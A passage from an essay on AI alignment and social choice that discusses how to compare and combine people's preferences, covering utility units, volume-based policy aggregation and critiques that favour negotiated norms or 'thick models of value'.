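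The welfare guarantees in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* come from Gölz and colleagues, so they use noise as the unit of utility. The survey also reports that collecting two comparisons from each person can reveal much more than collecting one. A single comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. With two, developers can, under mild conditions, identify the types of people in the population and then pursue any welfare function they choose, though they would still need to know how one type's unit of utility compares with another's.

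*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) usefully separates the statistical task of learning each party's preferences from the moral task of choosing a welfare function, such as the sum of the parties' utilities or the utility of the worst-off party. But both of these functions assume that utilities are measured in a common unit, and neither task includes choosing that unit.

Other proposals avoid units of utility by measuring how many options a person likes less than a given one. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) represent each policy an AI system could follow as a point in a geometric space, based on how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and use volumes in this space to apply voting rules. If Ann likes one policy better than policies filling 90% of the space, it is in her top tenth, whatever scale we use for her utilities. *Compromise by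 "multimatum"* (2026) also derives a common scale for two parties from a measure, which assigns a size to each set of options, so in both cases the unit is a share of the options. Hausman's objection that any way of counting options is arbitrary applies here too, because describing the same situations in more detail could change the volumes without changing anyone's preferences.

### Whether to combine preferences at all

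Some critics think all these proposals combine the wrong thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% didn't define values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, and 87% used utility maximisation. The lack of definitions is more informative than the use of preferences, which isn't surprising in most of the papers because the review found them by following citations to four works on training language models and other systems with human feedback.

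*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that the preferences developers collect may not reflect what people think is right. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Adding up their answers might measure their enjoyment, but it leaves out the claim of copyright holders, and it may be better to give them a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice insults to a minority, they will outvote those who do.

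Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that we can sometimes compare different people's preferences, as when we judge that one person's severe illness matters more than another's inconvenience at wearing a mask. But they think each such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. They also doubt that anyone could calculate what would best satisfy all of humanity's preferences, or that AI developers would have any incentive to build a system that did it. They want people to negotiate norms for each kind of system, such as the rules of the road for self-driving cars.

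*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preferences leave out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. Rankings based on behaviour also mix people's values with the effects of addiction and social pressure. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would represent why people value things and how their values relate to shared norms. It acknowledges that this approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

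Defenders of preferences can reply that we should leave out choices people make because of addiction, or count only what people would want if they were well informed. Edelman and colleagues answer that we need a moral standard from outside the theory to decide which preferences to leave out. They are right, so we should state that standard openly, but we don't necessarily have to stop combining the preferences that remain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves would keep using preferences as evidence of what people value.

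A more serious problem for negotiated norms is that people may not agree on any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms people would agree to hypothetically, and that people can use separate systems when those systems don't affect others much. They also think people will find it easier to agree on norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. That seems right for broad norms, such as a ban on helping users harm others. But Ann, Bob and Cleo can't have separate thermostats. If they agree only that the house should be comfortable for everyone, the system still has to decide how much of Bob's discomfort is worth a warmer evening for Ann.
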